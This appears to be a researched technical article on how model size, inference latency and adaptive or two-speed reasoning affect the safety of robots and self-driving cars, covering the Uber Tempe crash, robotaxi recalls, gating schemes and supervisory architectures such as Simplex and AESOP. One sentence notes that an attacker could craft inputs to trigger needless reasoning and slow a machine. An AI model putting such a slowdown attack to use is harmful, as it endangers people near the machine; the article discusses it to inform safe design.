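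Sunday's own tests suggest that varied training mattered a lot. In tests reported in *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), the company gave its model different amounts of general training data, followed by the same specialised training. Without the general data, the model folded clothes successfully in 96% of attempts in familiar conditions and 14% in unfamiliar ones. With an eighth of the data, the rates were 100% and 90%, and with all of it, both were 100%. Each rate comes from 50 attempts. In a larger test in varied homes, the final model succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts.

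A robot can fold clothes well without being quick, because a shirt on a bed stays where it is. Memo took a median of 2 minutes and 13 seconds per item, including any time it spent recovering from mistakes. Sunday shows Memo continuing to work while a child interferes with the laundry, but does not report how quickly the robot would stop if the child put a hand in the way.

### What runs in the car

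Tesla sells its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for cars with different generations of computer. It began fitting Hardware 3 in 2019 and its successor, Hardware 4 or AI4, in 2023. Version 13 of the software, released in late 2024, ran only on the newer computer. Tesla said in the release notes that this version used full-resolution video at 36 frames a second and halved the time between light reaching a camera and the car issuing a command. Hardware 3 cars stayed on version 12, and in October 2025 Tesla said it planned a "Lite" edition of version 14 for them.

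On an earnings call in October 2024, Elon Musk said that Tesla's Hardware 4 computer was several times as capable as Hardware 3 by some measures, that fitting the same functions into Hardware 3 took a lot of effort, and that the older computer might not be safe enough for driving without supervision. In January 2025 he said that Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computer for owners who had bought Full Self-Driving. His statements are unusually direct evidence that a company gives some customers a less capable system because of limited computing, and that its chief executive thought the difference could affect safety.

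Musk spoke about capability in general and did not single out latency. Latency still limits capability in a car, because a slow computer would need more time per frame to run a larger network, even one that fits in its memory, and a car in traffic doesn't have that time. Price matters too, since Tesla could remove much of the limit by replacing millions of computers with newer ones.

Nobody outside Tesla can easily check whether the older computers lead to more crashes. US rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, and the reporting form has fields for the hardware and software versions, but Tesla has had these details redacted from the public data. Even with the versions, a simple comparison would be misleading, because Hardware 3 cars are older, have different cameras and may have different kinds of owners. The software versions also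 differ in their training data, so a difference in crashes would not show the effect of model size alone.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes a more systematic process in a December 2025 article on its approach to safety. It trains large "teacher" models and distils them into smaller "student" models, because the students, unlike the teachers, have to run in real time on the car's computer. Waymo uses the teachers to train students for driving, simulating traffic and judging how well the car drove. Separate software in the car checks the driving model's planned path before the car follows it.

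Waymo therefore chooses smaller models partly for speed, but its safety record shows no sign that this makes its cars more dangerous than ordinary driving. By the time of the article, its cars had covered more than 100 million miles without a human driver, and the company reported less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers would have had over the same distance. That comparison covers the whole system, including its lidar, radar, maps and choice of roads. Measuring the loss from distillation would require knowing how often a student makes a mistake that its teacher would have avoided, which Waymo has not published.

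### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the software's decisions in its 2019 report.

| Time before impact | What the software concluded or did |
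|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the software took to be stationary |
| 4.2 s | The software classified her as a vehicle again |
| 3.9 to 2.7 s | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | It changed to an unknown object, partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around it |
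| 1.2 s | It changed back to a bicycle, now fully in the car's path, and began a one-second suppression of braking |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ended, the car began a gentle slowdown and a warning sounded |

The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when radar first detected her, roughly 110 m away. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needed about 28 m to stop, so it had detected her in plenty of time.

The Uber car detected the pedestrian but failed to brake because its software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going whenever it changed its classification of her. She was crossing at a steady pace, but after a reclassification the software could treat her as a stationary object beside the car's path. Uber had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside marked crossings.

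Uber's engineers deliberately delayed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. At 69 km/h, the car travels 19 m in that second.

When the pause began, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg and needed 26 m to stop. By a rough calculation, immediate full braking would have cut the speed at impact from the actual 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. The real reduction would have been smaller, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber's software limited how fast they could do so. The earlier resets probably mattered more, because a car that had recognised her path even two seconds before impact could have stopped.

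The crash is therefore strong evidence that delay can kill, but the delay came from rules that Uber's engineers wrote, not from a large model's running time. Nor is the crash evidence that a small model was to blame, since the Safety Board did not attribute the changing classifications to the network's size or a lack of computing power. A larger network might have settled on "pedestrian" sooner, but the rule about discarding earlier positions would have caused problems for any network that changed its classification.

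The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own, much simpler emergency braking system, which Uber switched off while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 16 km/h before hitting her in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so the results deserve some caution, but they suggest that a simple system that could brake immediately would have done better than Uber's more complex one, which was designed to delay braking.

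Model accuracy still affected response time in this case, because Uber added the pause to deal with false alarms from its perception software. A more reliable model might have made the pause unnecessary. A builder who chooses a weaker model to save 100 ms could lose much more time than that if the extra mistakes make a similar pause necessary.

The Safety Board named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for a poor safety culture. Uber later removed the suppression and made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. When the company replayed the crash with the revised software, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact.

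### More recent investigations

Recent US cases mostly concern wrong decisions, and their public descriptions do not list model size, limited computing or inference latency as causes. In May 2025, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software after one of its cars in Las Vegas wrongly predicted that another car would pull out in front of it. That month, Waymo recalled software that had let cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers. It issued another recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation of Tesla over cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane while using Full Self-Driving.

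Response time was central to one case in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 27 km/h to less than 10 km/h before the collision and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h. If that is right, the car's quick reaction reduced the harm. However, the comparison comes from the company under investigation, and it does not account for the possibility that a more cautious driver would have approached the school more slowly at drop-off time.

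These descriptions don't mention model size, but that is only weak evidence that it played no part. A recall notice describes the dangerous behaviour and the repair, usually a software update, and seldom explains how the network works. If a distilled model failed to recognise a chain across a driveway that its teacher model would have recognised, the notice might still mention only a risk of hitting chains.

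Accident records for robots are even less useful here. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US workplace-safety institute NIOSH, counted 41 robot-related workplace deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017, before the first VLAs existed. Most of the deaths involved stationary machines that struck people, often during maintenance.

Investigators could test the effect of model size by replaying the sensor recordings from a crash through both the model in the car and the larger one it was distilled from. Uber's replay in 2018 shows that this kind of test is practical. The test would be most informative for companies such as Waymo, which already have both models.

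## Systems that decide when to think longer

With adaptive compute, a single system can make routine decisions quickly and take longer on others. To think longer, it may switch to a larger network, run the input through more layers, or write out its reasoning before it acts. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in self-driving cars, puts the latency of fast driving models at about 50 ms and that of adaptive ones at about 100 to 300 ms.

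The gate has to pick out the decisions that need this extra computation, and it has to do so quickly.

### A parked van on a quiet street

Suppose a car is driving at 30 km/h along a quiet residential street. The road ahead is clear, and a van is parked at the kerb. A child behind the van, hidden from all of the car's sensors, is about to run into the road.

If the child comes out 4 m ahead, a car travelling at 30 km/h that responds within 50 ms and brakes at 7 m/s² hits the child at about 16 km/h. If the car first reasons for a second, it hits the child at 30 km/h. A car that had already slowed to 20 km/h could stop within 2.5 m. Extra reasoning is therefore useful before the child appears, while the scene still looks calm, because once the child is visible the car just needs to brake.

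This example is hard for a gate because difficulty, uncertainty and stakes are different. Difficulty is how much computation a good decision takes, uncertainty is how low the model's confidence in its choice is, and stakes are how much harm a mistake could do. A model may have low confidence about which of two empty lanes to take, although either would be fine. A crowded crossing may look difficult even when the right decision is to wait. On the street with the van, the scene is ordinary and the model may have high confidence in driving on, but a mistake could kill someone.

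| What the gate uses | When the machine thinks longer | On the street with the van |
|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | The fast model has no clear favourite among its possible actions | Probably no alarm, because driving straight on looks right |
| Unfamiliarity | The scene differs a lot from the training data | Probably no alarm, because parked vans are common |
| Learned estimate of benefit | Reasoning improved the decision in similar past cases | Depends on whether children ran out from behind vans in training |
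| Explicit rules about stakes | A condition chosen by engineers holds, such as a hidden area near the car's path | An alarm, if the engineers thought of this case |

Rules that trigger longer thinking when the stakes are high work best for hidden hazards, but engineers have to foresee each danger, and a rule about parked vehicles would trigger constantly on a street lined with them. The survey lists hidden hazards, ambiguous junctions and conflicting traffic rules among the cases that may need deeper reasoning.

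### What a gate's errors add up to

A gate's errors accumulate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car makes 10 decisions a second and one in 10,000 is hazardous. The gate flags 95% of the hazardous decisions and mistakenly flags 1% of the others.

The car makes 36,000 decisions an hour, of which 3.6 are hazardous. The gate misses 0.18 of these, or about one every five and a half hours. It also raises 360 false alarms an hour, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

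If the fast path takes 50 ms and the slow path takes 1 s, the mean latency is about

$$0.99 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 1000 \approx 60\ \text{ms}$$

This is close to the latency of the fast path alone, but the worst case is still a full second, and it occurs in every hazard the gate catches, when the car may have the least time to spare. As with the factory machines described earlier, a safe distance has to allow for the full second, unless the car can start to slow down while it reasons.

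A more cautious gate might flag 99% of hazards and raise false alarms on 5% of other decisions. It would miss only about one hazard every 28 hours. But the 1,800 false alarms an hour, at one second each, would occupy the slow path half of the time, and the mean latency would rise to about 98 ms.

Most hazards last for more than one decision, so the gate has several chances to catch each one. But the images from one second of driving are nearly identical, so a gate that misses a hazard in the first image will probably miss it in the next nine. If its errors were independent, it would almost never miss the same hazard ten times in a row.

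### Choosing between two networks

*NanoVLA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a gate that chooses between two networks for controlling a robot arm. The networks differ mainly in the language model that processes the instruction. The smaller network has 161 million parameters in total and the larger has 520 million, which is still small for a vision-language-action model.

The gate reads only the written instruction. To train it, the researchers counted how often the small and large versions succeeded at each task and estimated the probability that one was better than the other. With few trials, this estimate stays close to 50%, so the gate doesn't learn much from a lucky run. The robot uses the small version by default and switches to the large one if the gate predicts the large one's chance of success is above a threshold.

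| Test | Small version | Large version | Gate chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 78.7% | 80.4% | 84.1% |
| LIBERO-90 (90 short tasks) | 55.1% | 83.3% | 81.6% |
| Physical arm (11 tasks) | 79.5% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

A gate that chooses between the small and large versions can do better than either because each is better at some tasks. On LIBERO, the small version did better when the object varied (93.6% vs. 89.8%), and the large one did better when positions varied (87.2% vs. 81.6%). On LIBERO-90, the gate scored 1.7 points lower than the large version alone but used 41% fewer parameters on average.

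The robot still has to store both versions, so the gate doesn't reduce the memory it needs. The gate may not save much time either. NanoVLA processes the instruction once and reuses the result at every later step, so the choice of language model should have little effect on the latency of those steps. Chen and colleagues report that NanoVLA runs up to 52 times as fast as OpenVLA on a small Jetson, but this speedup comes from the whole design. They estimated OpenVLA's speed from that of its language model, because OpenVLA did not fit in the computer's memory.

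The gate's main safety weakness is that it doesn't use camera input. The instruction "put the cup on the table" leads to the same network whether the table is empty or a child's hand is resting on it.

### Always, never or sometimes reasoning

*AdaThinkDrive* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared driving models that always write out their reasoning, models that never do, and models that choose when to do so. It used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic in which other road users do not respond to the car. The NAVSIM score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, comfort and time to collision, but drops to zero if the car leaves the road or causes a serious collision.

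| Model | Score | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 88.3 | 0.68 s |
| Always reasons | 88.9 | 0.86 s |
| Chooses | 90.3 | 0.74 s |

The adaptive model reasoned in 96% of challenging scenes and skipped reasoning in 84% of simple ones. Choosing when to reason probably explains only part of its lead. In the most challenging scenes it almost always reasoned, yet it scored 89.8, compared with 87.8 for the model that always reasons. Its training must therefore have improved the plans themselves. The time saved is also small, because even a plan without reasoning takes 0.68 s. The benchmark doesn't penalise latency, so saving time doesn't raise the score.

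Luo and colleagues first labelled each scene by whether the car was near the edge of the road and whether any object was likely to affect it. The street with the van could easily be labelled simple under these criteria. The model was then trained to plan both with and without reasoning, and the training process could overrule a label if the other choice clearly scored better. Overruling the label for the van scene would require a training scene in which a child actually runs out.

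*STEER* (2026) does not use such labels, on the grounds that a scene's apparent difficulty is a poor guide to whether reasoning will help. Its model also plans the same scene with and without reasoning, and training raises the probability of whichever choice earns the higher reward. The model scored 91.2 on the same benchmark. However, training forces the model to try both options only when it is uncertain whether to reason. If the model already strongly favors skipping reasoning on a calm street, it will seldom try reasoning there, so training has little chance to correct a mistaken choice.

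The benefit of reasoning can be very small. In *SAGE-Drive*, Rong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a model with 4 billion parameters plan the next five seconds of driving in 1,497 recorded scenes, both with and without written reasoning. In 53.5% of scenes, reasoning brought the plan closer to the path the recorded car took, and in the other 46.5% it moved the plan further away.

They then trained a gate to predict how much reasoning would help, based on the shape of the quick plan and a summary of the sensor data. They tested it on 225 of the scenes.

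| Scenes planned with reasoning | Average distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5279 m |
| 20%, chosen at random | 1.5252 m |
| 20%, chosen by the gate | 1.5191 m |
| 35%, chosen by the gate | 1.5148 m |
| All | 1.5141 m |

The gate used reasoning on only a fifth of the test scenes and achieved about 64% of the improvement from using it on all of them. But the full improvement was only 1.4 cm, and the gate beat random choice by 6 mm, so the result has little practical importance. The reasoning was also far too slow for a moving car. Few scenes could be planned with it unless the deadline was close to 22 s, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 300 m in that time. The gate also picked its scenes by ranking the whole test set. A car cannot rank scenes it has not yet encountered, so it would need a fixed threshold instead.

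Rong and colleagues found that neither the car's speed nor the scene reliably predicted whether reasoning would help. Reasoning often improved the plan at one moment in a scene and worsened it at another. Part of the measured benefit may therefore come from random variation in the model's output, which no gate could predict.

Distance from a recorded path is also a poor measure of safety. If the recorded driver passed the van at 30 km/h and nothing happened, a plan that slows down counts as an error.

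The usefulness of a gate depends on the reasoning it triggers. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that reasoning helps robots only if the reasoning a model learns from is reliable and relevant to the action, and that making it longer or more explicit is not enough.

### A gate that can refuse to act

Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, gave their gate a third option. A robot arm can act at once, reason first or refuse the task. The gate measures how unfamiliar the situation is, using the features that the VLA itself extracts from the images and the instruction. It compares them with clusters of features from tasks that the robot completed successfully:

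$$D = \min_k \sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (z-\mu_k)}$$

Here $z$ is a list of numbers that summarises the current situation, $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$ and $\Sigma_k$ describes how widely the cluster spreads in each direction. $D$ is roughly the number of standard deviations between the situation and the nearest cluster. A small network uses this distance to select one of the three choices.

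If the choice is to reason, the model describes the objects and works out intermediate steps, and the system adds this text to the instruction. The gate then checks again, and the robot acts if the situation now counts as familiar and refuses otherwise.

The gate reached an F1 score of up to 87.5%, where 100% would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. It still reached 83% with only 5% of the training data, so a builder would not need thousands of failures to train it.

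The gate has two weaknesses in handling dangers like the one in the van example. It runs only once, at the start of a task, so it cannot respond to a child who walks into the kitchen a minute later. It also averages features across the whole image, so a small detail, such as a hand at the edge of the table, may hardly change the result.

### NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Edge

Adaptive reasoning is also used in models intended for cars. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a driving model with a backbone of about 2 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning only when needed. On DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for cars, the model takes 160 to 190 ms to get from camera image to planned path.

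NVIDIA's model itself determines when to write out its reasoning. According to *英伟达博客发声*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网, the model can instead output a special marker that means "routine driving". The cameras, image processing and path planner work as usual in either case. NVIDIA has not disclosed any separate component that assesses risk.

The model learned when to reason by training on about 3.7 million written explanations attached to 115,000 hours of driving video, or about 32 per hour. NVIDIA's labelling process finds moments when the car's behaviour changes, such as when it starts to brake, and a larger model explains the change. A driver slowing down beside a parked van could trigger an explanation, but a driver passing it at a steady speed probably would not, so the model could learn that such streets are routine. 雷峰网 also points out that the labels may pass on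 the larger model's biases.

The larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters. Its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), lists a peak memory use of about 72 GB on an H100 datacentre chip and describes use in the cloud. NVIDIA tested the models in different ways, so the published results do not show how much driving ability the smaller model loses.

| Model | Simulated driving | Distance from the recorded path (best of six predictions) |
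|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Score of 1.50 on 913 scenes | 0.911 m over 6.4 s |
| Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | Score of 1.37 on 913 scenes | 0.916 m over 6.4 s |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | 15.15 km per at-fault accident or departure from the road, on 875 scenes | 0.52 m over 5 s |

The Edge model's 0.52 m is the best figure of the three, but it isn't directly comparable with the others because it covers a shorter period, and paths are harder to predict further ahead. NVIDIA also used a different set of samples, chosen to be challenging, for the other two models.

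NVIDIA advertises a 48.9% improvement in simulated driving for the Edge model and attributes it to closed-loop reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in a simulator and learns from the results. The baseline was the best version of the model without this training, so the figure does not measure any benefit from adaptive reasoning. To measure that, NVIDIA would need to compare the finished model with versions that always or never reason, as Luo and colleagues did.

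Builders can also speed up the slow path, as NVIDIA does with the Edge model. The company stores the model's numbers in 8 bits and uses a small draft model to propose several words of reasoning at a time, which the main model checks together. If reasoning takes only slightly longer than acting directly, the gate's mistakes matter less.

### When the gate and the model miss the same hazards

The main objection to adaptive compute is that the gate may fail in the same cases as the fast model. If the fast model has not learned that a child could step out from behind a parked van, its confidence will stay high as the vehicle approaches one, and a gate that relies on that confidence will not trigger further computation.

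In the invented example, the gate flags 95% of hazards. Suppose the fast model would mishandle one hazard in five. If the gate's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the car mishandles 1% of hazards without any extra reasoning. If the gate misses only hazards that the model would also mishandle, that figure rises to 5%. The gate still flags 95% of all hazards, but only three-quarters of those the model would mishandle.

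This objection applies to most of the gates described here. Alpamayo 2 Edge and the models in *STEER* and in Luo and colleagues' paper decide for themselves when to think longer. Izzo and colleagues' gate uses the VLA's own features. SAGE-Drive's gate relies partly on the shape of the quick plan, and a straight path past a van has a normal shape.

One remedy is to add a second gate that works differently, such as one that uses a map of schools or a laser scanner that measures which areas are hidden from view. If the second gate also missed 5% of hazards, but independently of the first, the two together would miss a hazard about once every 110 hours instead of once every five and a half. False alarms would roughly double. But two gates trained on the same recordings could miss mostly the same hazards, and the second would then add little except false alarms.

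Engineers could also train the gate on rare hazards. Ordinary driving data is not enough, because the average benefit of reasoning about a parked van is tiny. Suppose a child runs out from behind one van in 100,000, and a collision lowers a driving score from 90 to zero. Preventing every such collision would raise the average score for streets with vans by only 0.0009 points. In the trial by Luo and colleagues, always reasoning and never reasoning differed by 0.6 points, more than 600 times as much. A gate trained on average scores will therefore fail to respond to this hazard unless engineers add many simulated children or penalize collisions much more heavily. Even then, it may trigger longer reasoning for children hidden behind vans but not behind skips or hedges.

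Builders can also set a cautious threshold so that the machine reasons more often. This reduces misses only if the gate rates hazards as at least slightly riskier than routine scenes. If it rates the street with the van among the safest, the machine won't reason there even with a threshold that triggers reasoning half the time. More reasoning can also make decisions worse, as it did in nearly half the scenes in SAGE-Drive. And an attacker could slow the machine down with input designed to trigger needless reasoning.

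For some hazards, a rule can replace the reasoning. A car could slow to 20 km/h whenever a parked vehicle hides part of the pavement close to its path. It would arrive later, but it would not need a gate to detect the danger or a model to reason about it in time.

*Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) avoids having to decide when to think longer by moving all the reasoning into training. The robot's model learns from written reasoning but produces none when it runs, so it is equally fast in every situation. This helps only if the model has learned enough to recognise a new danger without reasoning through it.

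Trials of adaptive reasoning have mostly measured average performance, which is a poor test of a gate meant to catch rare hazards. If one decision in 10,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 225 scenes has about a 2% chance of including a hazard. To measure a miss rate of 5% to within two percentage points, researchers would need about 450 separate hazards.

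## Fast controllers supervised by slower reasoning

Most adaptive systems either wait for the reasoning to finish or act without it. Builders can instead run two components at once, a fast controller that keeps the machine moving and a slower one that plans, monitors or intervenes. The fast controller never has to wait, but the builders must decide what the machine does in the seconds before the slower one responds.

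### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described an early version of this idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In his Simplex architecture, a capable but unproven controller runs the machine most of the time, and a simple controller that engineers have proved safe is ready to take over. A switching rule determines which one is in control. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

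The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. Engineers therefore work out a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the machine back without breaking a safety limit. For a machine that behaves roughly linearly, they can describe this region with a Lyapunov function:

$$V(x) = x^\top P x \le 1$$

Here $x$ is the machine's state, such as its position and speed relative to a safe target, and $P$ is a matrix chosen so that $V$ always falls while the simple controller is running. Under that controller, a machine that starts inside the region therefore stays there. If no state in the region breaks a limit, the machine is safe as long as it switches to the simple controller before leaving the region.

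Suppose a warehouse cart is heading for a wall at 2 m/s, and its simple controller brakes at 2 m/s². The cart needs 1 m to stop. If the switching rule checks the distance every 100 ms, the cart can travel another 0.2 m before the next check, so the rule has to switch at 1.2 m. If each check took two seconds, it would have to switch at 5 m, and the cart could do very little work near walls. (Both figures assume that the cart doesn't speed up between checks.)

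In Simplex, a fast, simple switching rule thus supervises the complex controller. Builders can therefore use a large neural network that nobody can verify, because safety does not depend on it. The Volvo emergency braking system that Uber switched off before the Tempe crash could have served as the simple controller.

Simplex works only for dangers that engineers can express as limits on measurable quantities. Distance to a wall is easy to measure, but no sensor measures whether a gathering crowd has made a landing site unsuitable.

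### AESOP: keeping every fallback open

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system with a fast anomaly detector, a slow language model that chooses a fallback, and a planner that gives the language model time to choose.

The detector uses a language model to turn a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this embedding, $e$, with embeddings $e_i$ from ordinary operation. In its simplest form, the anomaly score is

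$$s = 1 - \max_i \cos(e, e_i)$$

which is close to zero if the scene resembles at least one ordinary scene. Engineers set the alarm threshold from the ordinary scenes themselves, for example so that 95% of them fall below it. The detector is fast because the model only has to read the description and does not write out any reasoning.

After an alarm, a larger language model assesses whether the unusual scene is dangerous, then either selects a suitable fallback or lets the robot carry on. This takes much longer than raising the alarm, and if the robot is moving, some fallbacks could become impossible in the meantime.

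The planner prevents this by calculating a separate route to each fallback. If the slow model needs up to $K$ time steps to answer, all $m$ routes must begin with the same $K$ actions:

$$u_k^{(1)} = u_k^{(2)} = \dots = u_k^{(m)} \qquad \text{for } k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

The robot can carry out these shared actions without knowing which fallback the model will choose.

Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s and has enough battery for another 200 m. Landing site A is 120 m behind it and site B is 150 m ahead. If the language model takes three seconds to choose a site, the drone can keep flying towards B in the meantime. It will then be 150 m from A with 170 m of range left, so it can still reach either site. If the model takes five seconds, flying on would put the drone 170 m from A with only 150 m of range. To keep both sites within reach, the planner would have to do something else, such as fly a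 small circle for five seconds, which would leave just enough range for either site.

This approach handles latency very differently from shrinking the model. The language model can take as long as the robot's remaining options allow, and a faster model helps mainly by letting the drone continue on its way for longer. A false alarm also does less harm than in a system that stops while it reasons, although frequent alarms would make the drone circle a lot.

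In tests by Sinha and colleagues, the fast detector recognised anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned step by step, even when it used a fairly small language model. This is one of the clearer cases in which a small, fast model loses no accuracy, but the detector has an easier job because it only has to notice that a scene is unusual and has ordinary scenes for comparison. The researchers also tested the complete system on simulated and physical quadrotors, and it kept the landing options available while the language model reasoned.

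The planner's guarantee holds only if the language model answers within $K$ steps, the robot moves as the planner predicts, and every fallback is still reachable when the detector raises an alarm. It also depends on the detector raising that alarm, and like other gates that trigger on unfamiliar inputs, the detector would probably miss the child behind the parked van.

### FORTRESS: reasoning before the emergency

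AESOP starts its slow reasoning after the alarm and chooses from fallbacks that engineers have listed. Its successor, FORTRESS, does much of the reasoning earlier (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*).

During normal operation, large models that process images and text occasionally analyze the robot's surroundings, list what could go wrong and identify places where the robot would be safe. Because these places are identified in advance, a fast planner can find a route to one of them when a separate monitor raises an alarm. The route avoids areas that are dangerous because of what is in or near them, such as the space around a fire.

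FORTRESS classified situations as safe or unsafe more accurately than slow reasoning models that had to respond in real time, both in synthetic scenarios and on recordings from ANYmal, a four-legged robot. In simulation and on a physical quadrotor, it also improved safety and found workable routes more often.

Reasoning in advance suits dangers like the child behind the parked van, but it prepares the robot only for failures the large model predicted. A destination may also no longer be safe by the time the robot needs it, because a clear patch of pavement can fill with people in seconds. The fast planner therefore has to check the destination again, using whatever understanding of the scene it has.

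### Robots that run at two or three speeds

Commercial robots also combine fast and slow networks, but mostly to divide the work rather than to provide a proven backup. In the first version of Figure's Helix, from February 2025, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interpreted the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It passed a list of numbers to a network with 80 million parameters, which moved the humanoid's upper body 200 times a second. Helix 02 added a much faster network for balance and contact.

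The fast network in Helix uses each output of the large model for 22 to 29 cycles, so that output is always somewhat out of date. To prepare the fast network for this, Figure trained the system with the large model receiving slightly older images than the fast network received, matching the delay on the real robot. Because the fast network receives current camera images, it can also correct the hand's path between the large model's updates to its description of the task.

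Helix has no counterpart to the proven controller in Simplex. All of its layers are neural networks, and the fast ones don't take over when the slow one fails. It is also hard to give a humanoid a simple fallback, because it can fall over if its motors switch off.

### Gemini Robotics 2 and its supervisor

Google DeepMind separates the layers more clearly. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a vision-language-action model (VLA) that moves the robot and a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans tasks lasting several minutes and checks the VLA's progress. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the reasoning model can direct any VLA and work out the next step while the robot is still moving. It receives continuous video and can send commands over the same connection, so the robot doesn't have to pause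 between steps while the model reasons.

A supervisor has to track how far a task has progressed. ER 2 sorted video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy, better than the other models tested. In another test, which involved finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was right 91.3% of the time and its answers were off by 0.96 s on average. Hansen and Xu report that much larger models did about as well but took four times as long. The smaller model seems to have lost little accuracy on this task, but an error of almost a second is still enough to overfill a cup.

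Hansen and Xu found that ER 2 also halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. This is useful, but a language model is an odd choice as the only safeguard against a person coming too close. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct humanoids, points out that a simple monitor can enforce a rule such as halting when someone is within 0.5 m. The benchmark uses such rules as a preliminary test, on the grounds that a model that cannot keep to a numerical limit should not be trusted with vaguer safety goals.

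Response time supports the same conclusion. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.5 m in 0.31 s, so a robot with a 0.5 m distance limit would have to notice the person and stop completely within that time. If a supervisor took one second to react and the robot took another half-second to stop, the limit would have to be 2.4 m, and a robot that froze whenever someone came that close would get little done in a kitchen. It would be better to leave the distance limit to a scanner and a simple stopping rule, and use the reasoning model for hazards that no scanner can recognise.

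Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes making robots stop for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". ER 2 scored higher than its predecessor on tests of detecting people nearby, but those scores do not certify it as a safety device.

The release also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for models that direct a robot through software commands. It tests whether the model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is physically possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. These tasks are closer to a supervisor's job than those in ASIMOV-2.0, where models answered questions about scenes. *ARC* (2026), which proposes additional layers of governance for robots, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient. The benchmark tests how a model behaves, but it does not certify the complete machine or determine what a given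 robot may do at a given site.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November 2026. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents it as a VLA with better dexterity, reliability and safety, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* lists robots it can control, from tabletop arms to full humanoids. The new version upgrades the part that moves the robot, and the division of labour can stay the same because ER 2 works with any VLA.

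### Correcting a slow model's movements

The slow component's output is always based on an older view of the world. Two systems from 2026 address this by giving the newest image to a small, fast network, which adjusts the large model's output.

*Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes Real-Time EXPO-FT, a system in which a vision-language-action model prepares several candidates for the robot's next action chunk while the robot carries out the current one. When the next chunk is due, a small "edit" network uses the newest image to adjust each candidate. Another network estimates how likely each original and adjusted candidate is to succeed, and the robot carries out the best one. The robot learns to make these adjustments by trial and error.

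The researchers tested it on four physical tasks: balancing a ball on a plate, picking a block off a rotating plate, taking an object from another moving arm, and kicking a ball past a moving defender. The VLA took 67 ms to run. For every task except picking up the block, they added a 100 ms delay to simulate a larger model or a weaker computer. Each method had at most ten minutes of practice per task and then 30 trials.

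| Method | Successes in 120 trials |
|---|---|
| Small fast network without a VLA | 18 |
| VLA trained on demonstrations | 50 |
| The same, with real-time chunking | 72 |
| Earlier trial-and-error method (EXPO-FT), with real-time chunking | 100 |
| Real-Time EXPO-FT | 116 |

Success rose from 42% (50 successes) to 97% (116), but the correction from the newest image accounts for only part of that gain. Real-time chunking alone raised the number of successes from 50 to 72, and trial-and-error practice raised it to 100. The last 16 successes are the closest estimate of what the two-speed design adds.

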